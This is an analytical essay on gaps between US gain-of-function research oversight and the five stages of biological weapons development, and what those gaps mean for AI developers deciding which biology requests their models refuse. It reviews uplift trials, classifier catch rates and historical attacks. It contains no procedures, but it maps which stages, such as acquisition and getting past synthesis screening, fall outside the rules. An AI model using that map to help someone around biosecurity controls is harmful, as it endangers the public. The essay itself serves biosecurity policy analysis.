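# Weapons-development stages that US biological research oversight does not cover, and which other definitions could cover them in AI policy

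## Research oversight, weapons development and why AI developers borrow definitions

Biological weapons use disease-causing organisms, or poisons that organisms produce, to harm people, animals or crops. Two sets of rules are relevant to them. Research oversight governs what scientists may do with dangerous organisms in the laboratory, usually as a condition of public funding. Weapons control bans making and keeping such organisms for hostile use. The two developed for different reasons and use different definitions.

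AI developers also need definitions, because anyone can ask a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, about biology, and the developer has to decide which questions the model should decline. Developers can borrow wording from US research policy, but that wording mainly covers experiments that make an organism or toxin more dangerous. Someone who wanted a weapon would not necessarily need such an experiment. They might instead look for help obtaining an existing organism or toxin, producing it in quantity, putting it into a usable form, or getting past a supplier's checks.

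The two US categories that a developer would most likely cite in an AI policy are also out of date, because the text that defined them has been withdrawn. Dual-use research of concern (DURC), which dates from 2012, covers research whose results someone could readily misuse to cause serious harm. A pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential (PEPP), a term from 2024, is one that experimenters have modified so that it could cause a pandemic. In July 2026, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* replaced both with a new category, dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research.

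### Biological agents and dual use

The U.S. Government took its 2026 definition of "biological agent" from 18 U.S.C. 178, which defines terms for the federal crime of making biological weapons, and added toxins of biological origin. The definition covers any microorganism or infectious material, and any natural, engineered or synthesized component of one, that can cause disease or death in a living thing, spoil food, water or equipment, or damage natural resources. It therefore includes fungi that ruin crops as well as viruses that infect people.

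That definition covers known agents, meaning existing, unmodified pathogens or toxins, as well as engineered ones. The gap in coverage comes later, in the list of things a researcher must do to an agent before the research rules apply.

"Dual use" describes work that can serve good or bad ends. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recounts how, during the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used AI models trained on proteins to anticipate how the virus might change and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Someone with hostile aims could use the same capabilities. The review also distinguishes biosafety from biosecurity, which policy documents often confuse. Biosafety concerns accidents in legitimate work, while biosecurity concerns people who create, acquire or release harmful agents deliberately or without authorization. Research oversight deals with both, but a developer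 deciding what its model should refuse is mostly worried about biosecurity.

The official definition of dual-use research assumes that the researcher is honest and that the danger lies in what someone else might later do with the findings. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024), a briefing for US legislators, the 2024 policy applied the term to "research conducted for legitimate purposes" whose products could do good or harm. Adding "of concern" limited the term to research whose results someone could misapply, with little or no modification, to pose a significant threat. The assumption of an honest researcher makes sense for a funding agency, since a would-be attacker does not apply for a grant, but it fits an AI system less well because the person typing the question may be the attacker.

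### What a committee judges and what a state forbids

Under the U.S. Government's 2026 research oversight policy, a scientist who wants federal funding first attests in writing whether the proposed work meets the definition of DGOF research or could turn into it. If it might, the scientist and a review body at the same institution, with at least five expert members, weigh the risks against the benefits. If the funding agency is still interested, they prepare a fuller assessment and a plan for reducing the risk. An independent federal panel then reviews the file and makes a recommendation to the agency. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose current funding and access to federal life-sciences money for up to five years.

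This system relies largely on the threat of losing federal funding, which is weaker against people who don't seek that funding. In 2024 the Congressional Research Service noted that federal policy and guidance generally did not cover privately funded research. It found no overarching federal law on laboratory biosafety and biosecurity with enforceable penalties, apart from the Federal Select Agent Program, which registers the people and facilities that hold certain listed agents and toxins.

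A state that bans biological weapons prohibits work because of its purpose, regardless of who does it or who pays for it. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that outlaws these weapons, the test is whether an agent's type and quantity have a peaceful justification. The agent does not have to be novel, so a stock of an ordinary pathogen can breach the treaty if nobody can give a peaceful reason for holding it.

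Each approach relies on information that its users can normally get. A review committee has a named applicant, a stated aim and a described experiment, so it can largely trust the aim and concentrate on what the experiment would do. Investigators in a weapons case can infer a purpose from purchases, correspondence and stocks. An AI developer often has only a few lines of text from a stranger. It can tell what the person wants done but usually cannot verify why. Research definitions probably appeal to AI developers largely because they describe outcomes, such as "makes the agent more transmissible", that are visible in the request itself.

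### Five stages of weapons development

To describe the part of the problem that research rules leave out, one needs a vocabulary built around the making of a weapon. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) supplied one that is simple enough to use across different laws. OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, divided the process into five stages and wrote one research task for each. In plain words:

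- Ideation is deciding what to attempt and planning how to go about it.
- Acquisition is getting hold of the agent.
- Magnification is producing the agent in quantity.
- Formulation is putting the agent into a form that keeps and that someone could use.
- Release is exposing the intended target to the agent.

The process may include modifying the agent's biology, but none of these stages requires it, and a person could in principle go through all five with a known agent. In July 2025, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a system card (the document a developer publishes to describe a model's tests and safeguards), still used the same five stages to organize test questions. Its main threat scenario concerned novices who acquire or create known biological threats and then deploy them.

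Many companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA check the sequences ordered and the customers who order them, a practice known as synthesis screening. Deceiving a company to get past these checks is part of the acquisition stage rather than a sixth stage, because the person does it to obtain something. OpenAI treated it this way in 2024, when graders considered it as part of the acquisition task instead of scoring it as a separate task. A rule against acquiring an agent for harmful use can therefore cover the deception too, but a rule about screening alone does not cover the rest of acquisition.

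### Uplift

AI developers usually ask about uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than with the other resources available to them. They focus on this rather than on whether a model contains dangerous information, because libraries and websites contain such information too.

Measuring how much an AI system helps requires a comparison. OpenAI's 2024 study compared people who had the internet and GPT-4 with people who had only the internet. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) uses the same baseline and gives the same reason, that the internet is the most accessible alternative to an AI system. In Anthropic's trials, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefense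 experts graded the plans.

Uplift therefore depends on more than the information itself. The same answer may help a novice a lot and a virologist not at all. A fact that anyone can find in a minute gives little uplift, even if it sounds alarming. Patient help with a procedure that keeps failing may give much more, even when all of the information is already in print. Anthropic emphasizes that material on the internet is cluttered and contradictory, and that a website cannot help in real time when somebody gets stuck. Both companies also concede that a written plan is some way from a weapon. Producing a weapon also takes materials, hands-on skill and persistence, which written tests measure poorly.

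Under the US research categories, a review committee considers what an experiment would do to an agent, whereas an uplift study measures how much a model's answers would help a person. In 2024, OpenAI drew a related distinction between two ways AI might add to the danger, by widening access to known threats or by helping to create new ones. It chose to study access first because it judged that risk more immediate. Research rules mainly address the creation of new threats. A model could therefore give a novice a great deal of uplift with an agent that scientists have studied for a century, without anyone doing the kind of experiment that a DGOF review looks for.

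### Why developers look for an anchor

An anchor is an existing legal or policy definition that an AI developer borrows to decide what its model may help with. Developers need anchors because they have many such decisions to make. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes how OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests that are explicitly harmful or that enable bioweapons work. For dual-use requests, the models give the general public high-level explanations and withhold actionable steps. A person or a program has to decide which group each request belongs to.

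Much of this sorting is automatic. The system card for ChatGPT agent describes a first filter that picks out conversations about biology and a second model that decides which category of OpenAI's own biological taxonomy a response falls into. On a deliberately difficult test set labeled by biology experts, the second model caught about 84 percent of the content it was meant to catch, and about 35 percent of what it flagged did not belong there. OpenAI accepted the false alarms in order to miss less. These figures come from one system in mid-2025 and from hard cases only, so they are a poor guide to ordinary traffic, but they give some idea of how much depends on where a category ends.

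Borrowing an existing definition has advantages over writing a new one, though hard cases remain hard. The text is public, so users can see what it covers and outsiders can check whether the company follows it. Experts have also already debated it. In the United States, the Congressional Research Service traces the public dispute over gain-of-function research to 2011 and two federally funded projects on avian influenza, and officials revised their policies several times afterwards. A settled text also gives staff and classifiers the same standard to apply. This matters because, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, developers and policymakers have yet to establish clear, consistently applied boundaries around the riskiest capabilities. If each company sets its own boundaries, a person whom one model refuses can try another.

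People working on AI already use terms from research oversight. The training OpenAI gave participants in its 2024 study covered the seven experimental effects in the DURC policy then in force, although the tasks themselves followed the five stages. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and Hanke, 2026) proposes five "Biosecurity Data Levels" for the data that developers use to train biological AI models, a name that recalls laboratory biosafety levels.

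However, borrowed definitions can change. The 2014 DURC policy applied to a list of 15 agents and toxins. The 2024 policy covered all 68 agents and toxins then on the select agent list, along with other pathogens. The 2026 policy dropped the list-based approach. A company that had built the 2014 list into a filter would have needed to revise the filter twice to keep up.

A more basic difficulty would remain even if the text never changed again, because the US categories, old and new, depend mainly on how an agent is changed. If a user asks an AI system for help making a virus spread better, the request falls within them because increased transmissibility is among the outcomes they name. A request for help obtaining the same virus unmodified falls outside them, unless the virus is eradicated or extinct and someone would have to recreate it. Other laws may well forbid what the second user has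 in mind, but a developer that had adopted only the research definition would not have adopted those laws with it.

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a set of 542 AI test prompts from the biosecurity organization SecureBio, had to work around this gap. It labels one tier of content "Biomedical DURC" and would open that tier to verified scientists. It puts detailed help with obtaining live high-risk pathogens and with getting past DNA synthesis screening in a separate tier, "Catastrophe Avoidance", along with some questions about engineered organisms. It recommends tighter restrictions for that tier, keeping its contents out of training data and having models refuse general users who ask for them. *BioTIER* therefore ranks some of the help that the DURC label leaves out as more dangerous than most of what the label covers.

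## How the US test decides which research is covered

The ban on federal funding applies only to work that meets every element of the 2026 definition of DGOF research. The work must be life sciences research, involve a biological agent, and seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes. It must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", a defined term, and have some connection to federal money. Almost every stage of weapons development, in its usual form, fails to meet at least one of these elements, though which one varies by stage. It is unclear whether formulation does.

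### Research, agents, consequences and funding

The U.S. Government defines life sciences research broadly, as research on the study or use of living organisms, viruses or their products, in any discipline or application of biology. The policy does not define "research" separately. The word ordinarily means an effort to find something out or develop something new, which does not easily fit buying a known pathogen or growing more of it by an established procedure. Releasing an agent on a target is not research in any natural sense of the word. But a funded project can include plenty of routine purchasing and growing, so this element mostly excludes people who are not doing science, and does not reliably exclude acquisition or magnification.

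The policy covers only research "with a biological agent", which excludes most of the ideation stage because a person who is still deciding what to attempt has no agent to work with. The requirement excludes very little else, because the policy's definition of a biological agent, taken from the weapons statute, includes ordinary natural pathogens as well as engineered ones.

Significant negative societal consequences are substantial harms to public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. The policy's examples include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, and trade losses in an important farm commodity. Lesser effects in several sectors can together count as significant, and so can an "information hazard", meaning harm from the spread of knowledge. Any serious attempt at a weapon would normally meet this element, which mainly serves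 to exclude minor experiments. For example, a botanist who changed which garden plants a mild fungus infects would have produced one of the seven outcomes, but the work would not be expected to cause harm on this scale. Where research contributes to vaccines or treatments, reviewers also weigh that benefit against the possible harm.

Under the policy, agencies may not fund DGOF research. They may fund "potential DGOF research", which could produce one of the outcomes, but only after the independent federal panel has reviewed the project to make sure it does not meet the full definition. An outcome counts as potential if relevant experts would expect it to have a non-trivial likelihood, rather than consider it technically possible but highly unlikely.

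The funding element determines who must follow the policy: scientists who receive or apply for federal life-sciences money, the institutions that receive it and the agencies that provide it. An institution with any such funding must evaluate all of its life sciences research and report DGOF and potential DGOF work that other sponsors pay for. For institutions without federal funding, equivalent oversight is only "strongly encouraged", although neglecting it may hurt a later funding application. In a footnote, the U.S. Government acknowledges that stopping all such research in the country would take further legislation. Someone working privately on a weapon is therefore outside the policy at every stage, including when they modify the agent. An AI developer that borrows the definition can easily drop the funding element, because it has no reason to care who pays for the work.

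### The seven outcomes

Most of the sorting happens at the list of outcomes. In plain words, they are:

1. Making the agent's harmful consequences worse. This includes creating mirror organisms, which are hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary cells.
2. Disrupting a beneficial immune response to the agent, or the effectiveness of immunization against it.
3. Making the agent resistant to useful preventive measures or treatments, or helping it to evade detection.
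4. Increasing the agent's stability or transmissibility, or the ability to disseminate it.
5. Altering which hosts or tissues the agent infects.
6. Making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to the agent.
7. Generating or reconstituting an eradicated or extinct agent.

Most of the listed outcomes describe changes that make an agent more dangerous, but outcome 7 covers recreating an extinct virus even if the scientist doesn't alter it. The categories therefore cover more than enhancement, contrary to what critics often say. The U.S. government's *Implementation Guidance for the United States Government Policy for Oversight* (2024), issued alongside that year's policy, explains that such work is included because an accident or theft involving an eradicated or extinct pathogen could have unusually severe consequences, even if nobody had made the pathogen more virulent or transmissible.

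Outcome 6 is a partial exception because it concerns the population's susceptibility, and a researcher could meet its wording without altering the agent. The 2024 guidance's only examples of the equivalent item were altered pathogens and toxins that weaken immune defenses, which suggests that officials had enhancement in mind there too. Outcome 4 is the hardest to classify and is discussed below.

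Outcome 3 is partly relevant to synthesis screening, because the U.S. government's 2024 guidance listed changes to an agent that defeat sequence screening as examples of reduced detectability. Deceiving a supplier about who is placing an order, or why, does not change the agent, and none of the seven outcomes covers it.

The table applies the definition to the five stages, on the assumption that a federally funded institution does the work. Otherwise, every stage would fail the test for lack of federal funding.

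| Stage | Why it normally falls outside | What the definition may still cover |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | It involves no biological agent | Plans for a covered experiment in a funding proposal |
| Acquisition | The agent is the same before and after | Recreating an eradicated or extinct agent (outcome 7) |
| Magnification | It yields more of the agent without changing it | New production methods, on a wide reading of outcome 4 |
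| Formulation | It does so only on a narrow reading of outcome 4 | Research that makes an agent keep better or easier to disseminate |
| Release | It is an act rather than research | Research on dissemination, on a wide reading of outcome 4 |

The case for covering acquisition is weakest, because obtaining a natural pathogen, whether through an ordinary order, theft or fraud, produces none of the seven outcomes. Whether magnification, formulation and release are covered depends on how broadly "ability to disseminate" can be read, and the history of the list offers some guidance on that.

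### From weaponization to gain of function

The list goes back to *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, a 2004 National Research Council report usually called the Fink report after Gerald Fink, the biologist who chaired the committee that wrote it. The committee named seven kinds of experiment that deserved review before scientists carried them out or published them. Six involved work such as making vaccines ineffective, making agents resistant to treatment, increasing their virulence and widening their range of hosts. The seventh was any experiment that would enable the weaponization of a biological agent or toxin.

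The term "weaponization" would have let US policy cover much of formulation and release, and perhaps some of magnification, whether or not anyone had modified the agent. The federal policies did not keep the word, and their wording is narrower. The first of them, which the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) summarizes, set up regular review of government-funded or government-conducted research with certain high-consequence pathogens and toxins. Its list of seven effects included increasing an agent's stability, transmissibility or "ability to disseminate", and it added the recreation of eradicated or extinct agents. A likely reason for the change is that reviewers can look for greater stability in an experimental plan, whereas "weaponization" suggests a purpose that an honest applicant does not have.

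The 2014 policy kept the seven effects and made universities and other research institutions responsible for finding the research that met them. The National Institutes of Health, the largest public funder of biomedical research, gave its grantees one year from September 24, 2014 to set up the necessary arrangements (NIH 2014). A separate framework followed in 2017 for pathogens that could cause a pandemic and whose transmissibility or virulence experimenters had enhanced. It excluded naturally occurring pathogens.

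*United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) merged the two lines of policy. Its Category 1 covered DURC and had three conditions: the work involved a listed agent or toxin, experts could reasonably anticipate one of nine outcomes, and the institution or funding agency judged that the results could readily be misused to cause serious harm. The list of outcomes had grown to nine mainly because transmissibility, virulence and toxicity each had its own item. Stability and the ability to disseminate shared another.

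Category 2 covered research involving pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential (PEPPs). A pathogen qualified as a PEPP only if experiments had enhanced its transmissibility or virulence, or had disrupted existing immunity to it. The definition explicitly excluded wild-type pathogens circulating in nature or recovered from it. The U.S. government accepted that some of these were "pathogens with pandemic potential", meaning that they could probably already spread widely and cause serious disease. Research on them could still stay outside Category 2 as long as it did not enhance them.

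Eradicated and extinct pathogens were again an exception. Category 2 covered generating, using, reconstituting or transferring one with pandemic potential, as well as using or transferring an existing PEPP. Transfer was the closest that the US research categories came to acquisition. The 2026 list keeps only generating and reconstituting, but it covers any eradicated or extinct biological agent, not just those that could cause a human pandemic. A laboratory that receives a sample of an extinct pathogen from another laboratory has not obviously generated or reconstituted anything. The transfer would have needed a Category 2 review under the 2024 policy, but outcome 7 may not apply to it.

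The 2024 categories were due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. According to *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*, a University of Minnesota guidance page for its researchers, the order paused research that could make a naturally occurring pathogen or toxin more dangerous and called for a replacement policy within 120 days. On May 7, NIH, the main US funder of biomedical research, announced in its *Implementation Update* that the order's definitions superseded the agency's implementation of the 2024 policy. NIH had thus set the 2024 categories aside, though the policy remained formally in place until July 2026.

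In June 2025, NIH issued a second notice, *Implementation Update* (2025), on terminating or suspending the affected projects. Under the definition NIH gave its grantees, which the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025) quotes, research was dangerous if it could cause disease by making an infectious agent or toxin more pathogenic or more transmissible. The concern was almost certainly enhancement, and proposals in Congress had a similar focus. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) describes a Senate bill from February 2025 that would have denied federal research grants to institutions conducting gain-of-function work on certain pathogens.

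The replacement policy is dated July 20, 2026, more than ten months after the order's deadline. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes it as a move away from a limited list of regulated pathogens towards the potential consequences of research. That is true of the agents, but the seven outcomes that replaced the nine items of Category 1 closely follow the wording of 2012, including the phrase about dissemination.

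### Does outcome 4 cover formulation?

On a narrow reading, outcome 4 applies only when a scientist alters the organism or toxin itself so that it survives longer, spreads more easily or is easier to disperse. A wide reading also includes developing better ways to preserve or disperse an unaltered agent. Some formulation research would then fall under a definition that supposedly excludes the whole formulation stage.

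The wide reading fits the policy's grammar better. Outcome 3 refers to an agent and "its ability to evade detection", so the ability belongs to the agent. Outcome 4 refers to the ability "to disseminate the biological agent", which most naturally belongs to a person or a method, because the agent is what somebody disseminates. If the phrase referred only to an agent's natural tendency to spread, it would add nothing to "transmissibility", which comes just before it. The wide reading also makes more sense for toxins, which the policy counts as biological agents. They do not pass from one victim to the next as an infection does, so they usually reach people in quantity only if somebody spreads them.

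At least in 2024, U.S. officials also thought that words nearly identical to outcome 4 could cover research on several of the supposedly missing stages. Government guidance that year gave examples of the risks associated with each Category 1 outcome. Most of the examples under stability and dissemination described changes to a pathogen or toxin, but the last was the development of "a method for producing or disseminating large quantities" of one. That example requires no modification. It also extends past formulation, because producing large quantities is magnification and disseminating them is release.

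The rest of the 2026 policy supports the narrow reading. The U.S. Government introduces DGOF research as work that "enhances a property or properties of a biological agent" and so makes the agent more dangerous. Containers, dispersal devices and the size of a stock are not properties of the agent. The category's name also supports this reading, since the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* uses "gain of function" to refer to genetic mutations that give an organism a new or enhanced trait. But the name is only limited evidence, because the category also includes toxins and unmodified extinct agents.

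In a footnote to the 2024 policy, the U.S. government explained the item on stability and dissemination as "improving characteristics of the pathogen or toxin", which also supports the narrow reading. The guidance repeated that explanation alongside its example about large quantities. Its drafters may have regarded production methods as an extension of the main idea, or they may have overlooked the tension between the explanation and the example. Either way, the guidance interpreted a policy that no longer exists, and the 2026 text does not adopt its examples.

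A broad reading also has more serious consequences under the 2026 policy. Under the 2024 policy, reading Category 1 broadly led to a review and a risk-reduction plan, after which the work could often proceed. Research that meets the 2026 definition cannot receive federal money at all. If every improvement in growing or preserving a pathogen counted, the ban could threaten vaccine manufacture and the preparation of reference samples for diagnostic tests. The definition also requires significant societal consequences, which would exclude much of this work from the ban, but scientists would first have to argue their case. In its official summary, the U.S. Government says it does not intend to impede research that advances biomanufacturing, and the policy itself does not prohibit the development of essential medical products. An agency that wanted to honor those assurances would have good reason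 to read outcome 4 narrowly.

The wide reading fits the wording better, at least for research that aims to improve dissemination, but the narrow reading fits the rest of the policy better and funding agencies seem more likely to adopt it. The case for the wide reading is weakest for production in quantity, because the 2026 text does not mention it and a larger stock is not by itself easier to spread.

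Even the widest reading would leave out much of what worries AI developers, because the work must still be research and must increase something. The 2024 example concerned a person who develops a method. Someone who follows an established method with an ordinary pathogen has not increased what is possible, even if they could not have done it without an AI model's help.

### What official guidance exists so far

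Agencies could settle the meaning of outcome 4 in the guidance they now have to write. Counting from July 20, the federal review panel should exist by October 18, 2026, and the funding agencies should issue their guidance by November 17. Institutions have until January 16, 2027 to set up their own review bodies, name a responsible official and train their researchers. The policy gives agencies 180 days to produce the guidance in one passage but 120 in another. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from July 28, uses the shorter period.

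Searches in early October 2026 found no agency guidance under the new policy, no announcement of the review panel and no published list of the foreign entities with which the policy forbids collaboration. The July notice from NIH repeats the general definition without interpreting any of the seven outcomes. Projects that grantees had already identified as potential DGOF research remain suspended. In early September, NIH still described them on its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page as paused until the agency had set its own requirements.

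Scientists have noticed the lack of detail. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a news digest item from the Society of Environmental Journalists, reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the vague wording will complicate the rules. Agencies probably won't publish openly conflicting answers, because the Executive Office of the President must clear all their implementation plans. But until guidance appears, an AI developer that cites outcome 4 as covering formulation is relying on its own interpretation.

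### Purely computational research

The policy also has an exemption for purely computational, or in silico, research, which is not prohibited unless it involves a foreign country, institution or individual of concern. This exemption matters more to AI developers than to most laboratories. The U.S. Government applies it both to developing models and software and to using them to design new forms of biological agents. The ordinary rules apply if a proposal includes plans to create or modify an agent based on such a design and that work would be DGOF or potential DGOF research.

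The 2024 policy went slightly further. It encouraged institutions to oversee computational research, whoever funded it, if the resulting models could directly help someone design a PEPP or a new kind of agent or toxin. This oversight was voluntary, but the policy did identify the models as something to assess. Under the 2026 policy, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy instead convenes an interagency group to monitor developments where biology and AI meet. The group has no deadline, and the policy gives it no power to set rules.

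The exemption is reasonable for a funding agency. A design on a computer cannot infect anyone, and much computational biology helps with vaccines and treatments. The agency also gets another chance to intervene when someone proposes to make the organism. An AI developer may not get that chance, because a user can take the design elsewhere. A developer that based its own policy on the whole US policy would exempt the kind of help its product provides. It could instead borrow only the seven outcomes and apply them to what a user is trying to achieve. That would cover computational work, but it would still leave out acquisition and most of magnification.

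### Why the definition is narrow

The gaps look less like oversights given the policy's purpose. The U.S. Government's summary describes it as a ban on federal funding for research that poses the highest risks to society "without commensurate benefits". It specifies which experiments agencies should not support, and its penalties are those of a funder. Recipients must confirm that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay them, which helps the government bring a claim under the False Claims Act if they lie. The review panel may also audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project raises no DGOF concern. These measures would do little to stop someone secretly producing a weapon.

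Federal criminal law, in 18 U.S.C. 175, already prohibits developing, producing, acquiring or possessing a biological agent for use as a weapon. The 2026 policy also expressly leaves in place the rules on exports and on who may hold and transfer select agents. There was no need for the policy to ban the purchase of a natural pathogen, because other rules already controlled access to the most dangerous ones.

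A wider definition would also have interfered with ordinary public-health work. The 2024 policy listed activities that would not normally fall under Category 2, including disease surveillance, basic study of samples containing unenhanced pathogens, antiviral drug development, and vaccine production. All of these can involve obtaining dangerous natural pathogens, and some involve growing them. Excluding wild-type pathogens let this work continue without a special review for pandemic risk.

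Research oversight can cover known agents when its aim is laboratory safety. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing the agency's guidelines on genetically engineered material with a biosafety policy for all biohazards, and is open for comment until October 19. According to its table of proposed changes, the draft would apply to wild-type agents that cause human disease, and to toxins, wherever NIH-supported institutions use them in laboratory research. A scientist growing an unmodified pathogen would therefore come under the policy. The local committee, however, would focus on safe handling and accident reporting. An AI developer could borrow the draft's list of biohazards but would need another source for deciding which uses of them its model should refuse to help with.

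## What past attacks and AI studies show about each stage

The stages that the US research definition leaves out matter to an AI developer only if people need help with them and an AI system can provide it. Past attacks offer some evidence of where people succeeded and failed, although the best-documented ones predate modern AI. Since 2023, researchers have also measured how much AI systems help people plan or carry out biological work.

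### Three historical cases

In 1984, members of the Rajneeshee religious commune in Oregon contaminated restaurant food in The Dalles with salmonella, a common cause of food poisoning. They hoped to keep voters at home during a county election. Health investigators counted 751 illnesses and no deaths. The group had not modified the bacterium. It bought a sample through its own medical laboratory and grew more, so acquisition, magnification and release all succeeded. Officials at first blamed poor hygiene among restaurant workers. The attack came to light about a year later, when the commune's leader publicly accused his former aides.

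Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, had much more money and several trained scientists, but it achieved far less with biology. In the first half of the 1990s it repeatedly tried to produce and release known agents. Investigators have not traced any death or illness to these attempts, and nothing in the public record suggests that the group used a successfully modified agent. It had trouble at the acquisition, magnification and release stages. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and his colleagues interviewed imprisoned former members for a history published in 2011. They concluded that the biological program had failed, while the chemical program was more capable than outsiders had realized. The group's best-known attack, which killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995, used the chemical agent sarin.

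In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax to American news organizations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The bacterium was an existing laboratory strain, and investigators found no sign of genetic engineering. The sender succeeded at every stage from acquisition to release. The Justice Department concluded in 2010 that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefense laboratory, who had died before prosecutors could charge him. In 2011, a National Research Council committee found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to determine where the material came from. If the department was right, the sender had little difficulty acquiring the agent because he already worked with it.

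A rule that covered only enhancement would have missed all three cases. The formulation of the material in the 2001 letters might have met outcome 4 of the seven in the current US definition, but only on the wide reading of that outcome. The definition was not written to cover anything else the perpetrators did.

Three cases are too few to show how often attackers fail at each stage, and those who gave up early may have gone unnoticed. The cases are also weak evidence of how bad an attack could be, because the biological attacks killed five people in total, all in 2001, whereas a pandemic can kill millions. So although the historical record shows that an attacker does not need a modified agent, it is not evidence that known agents are the greater danger.

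### Written plans

OpenAI's 2024 study, the source of the five stages, also scored each stage separately. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had GPT-4 as well as the internet, and the other half had only the internet. Graders scored each answer out of 10 for accuracy without knowing who had used GPT-4. Access to GPT-4 raised the biologists' average score by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons.

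The experts used a research version of GPT-4 that answered every question, while the students used the ordinary version and spent some of their time dealing with its refusals. The experts' larger gain therefore does not show that experts can benefit more from AI than students can.

Results varied somewhat by stage. On the magnification and formulation tasks, access to GPT-4 brought the students up to the level of experts who had only the internet. This result is the most relevant to the gap in oversight, because the US research definition covers neither stage clearly. The evidence is weak, however, because each stage had only one task, each group had about 25 students, and OpenAI found no statistically significant difference at any individual stage. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so the study's design is now more useful than its numbers.

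In another early experiment, RAND, a US research organization, had 15 teams plan a biological attack, some with a language model from the summer of 2023 and some without. RAND found no significant difference in viability between the two groups' plans, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026).

Results were different by 2025, when Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reported on the planning trial described earlier, which had eight to ten participants in each group. Participants with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, while those who also had an unsafeguarded Claude Opus 4 scored 63 percent, an uplift that Anthropic calculated as 2.53 times. The uplift was 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.53 times for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7.

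Anthropic had decided that uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that five times or more would add significantly to it. Claude Opus 4's result was below 2.8, but so close that the company could not rule out that the model needed stronger safeguards. That seems reasonable with groups this small, where two or three unusual participants could have moved the ratio above 2.8. A plan that scored 63 percent was much better than most novices could write alone, but it was still not workable, because every participant's plan contained critical failures, including the plans of those who had used the stronger model.

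Anthropic's use of "acquisition" is also broader than OpenAI's stage of the same name. Anthropic asked for a detailed end-to-end plan and graded it on the key steps, then published a single score, 2.53. People outside the company and its testing partners can't tell from that score whether the help was concentrated in obtaining the agent or in some later step.

Two trials from 2026 divide the process more finely. Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, had participants plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For the biological plans, experts separately graded the sections on obtaining resources, production, weaponization, deployment, and self-protection and evasion, scoring each for accuracy and completeness and estimating its chance of success. The participants had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the field.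 Because the organizers assigned participants an agent and a target, the trial did not test most of the ideation stage.

Gupta and colleagues also distinguished between using a model to write a plan and using it to improve an existing one. One group had the model from the start, another planned without it on the first day and revised with it on the second, and a third never had it. Experts sometimes rated the instructions in the assisted plans as highly as those of an experienced teacher with a doctorate. But the researchers confirmed material uplift for only one of the four types of weapon, a non-biological one. A model can therefore give expert-quality instructions without making a plan measurably better than one written with a search engine, at least under the statistical test Amazon set in advance.

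The AI developer Reflection compared its new model with Kimi K3, a rival's model, rather than with the internet (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Novices drafted a plan for reconstructing a virus that could serve as a weapon. Four-fifths of the score came from a set of indicators and one-fifth from how far the plan got through the sequence of stages. The trial was small, and Reflection states that its results were not statistically significant. The choice of baseline matters more than the result. If people can already get the same help from another model, a new one adds little danger by this measure, even when both help much more than a search engine does. Low uplift over a competitor's model therefore does not show low uplift in the sense that OpenAI and Anthropic use.

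### Knowledge tests and computer-based tasks

Most of the tests that companies run do not involve human participants. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review for the research group Epoch AI, found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's biological evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. These tests are easy to repeat and let researchers compare models over time. Models soon matched or outperformed human experts on most of them, including a laboratory troubleshooting test on which specialists average about 22 percent in their own fields.

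Ho and Berg argue that a low score on such a test is reassuring but a high score is ambiguous. A model that cannot answer basic questions about laboratory work will probably not be much help in a laboratory, but one that can may still be of limited use to a novice, who does not know what to ask or when an answer is wrong. The tests also concentrate on the laboratory biology that scientists publish about, so developers learn little from them about a model's ability to help with formulation or release.

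In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices the same kind of test. The 57 participants worked on eight sets of computer-based problems, some for as long as 13 hours. Ten had no science background and alternated between working with and without AI systems. The other 47 had technical training and did their task under only one of those conditions. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts using the internet on three of the four problem sets for which the researchers had expert scores.

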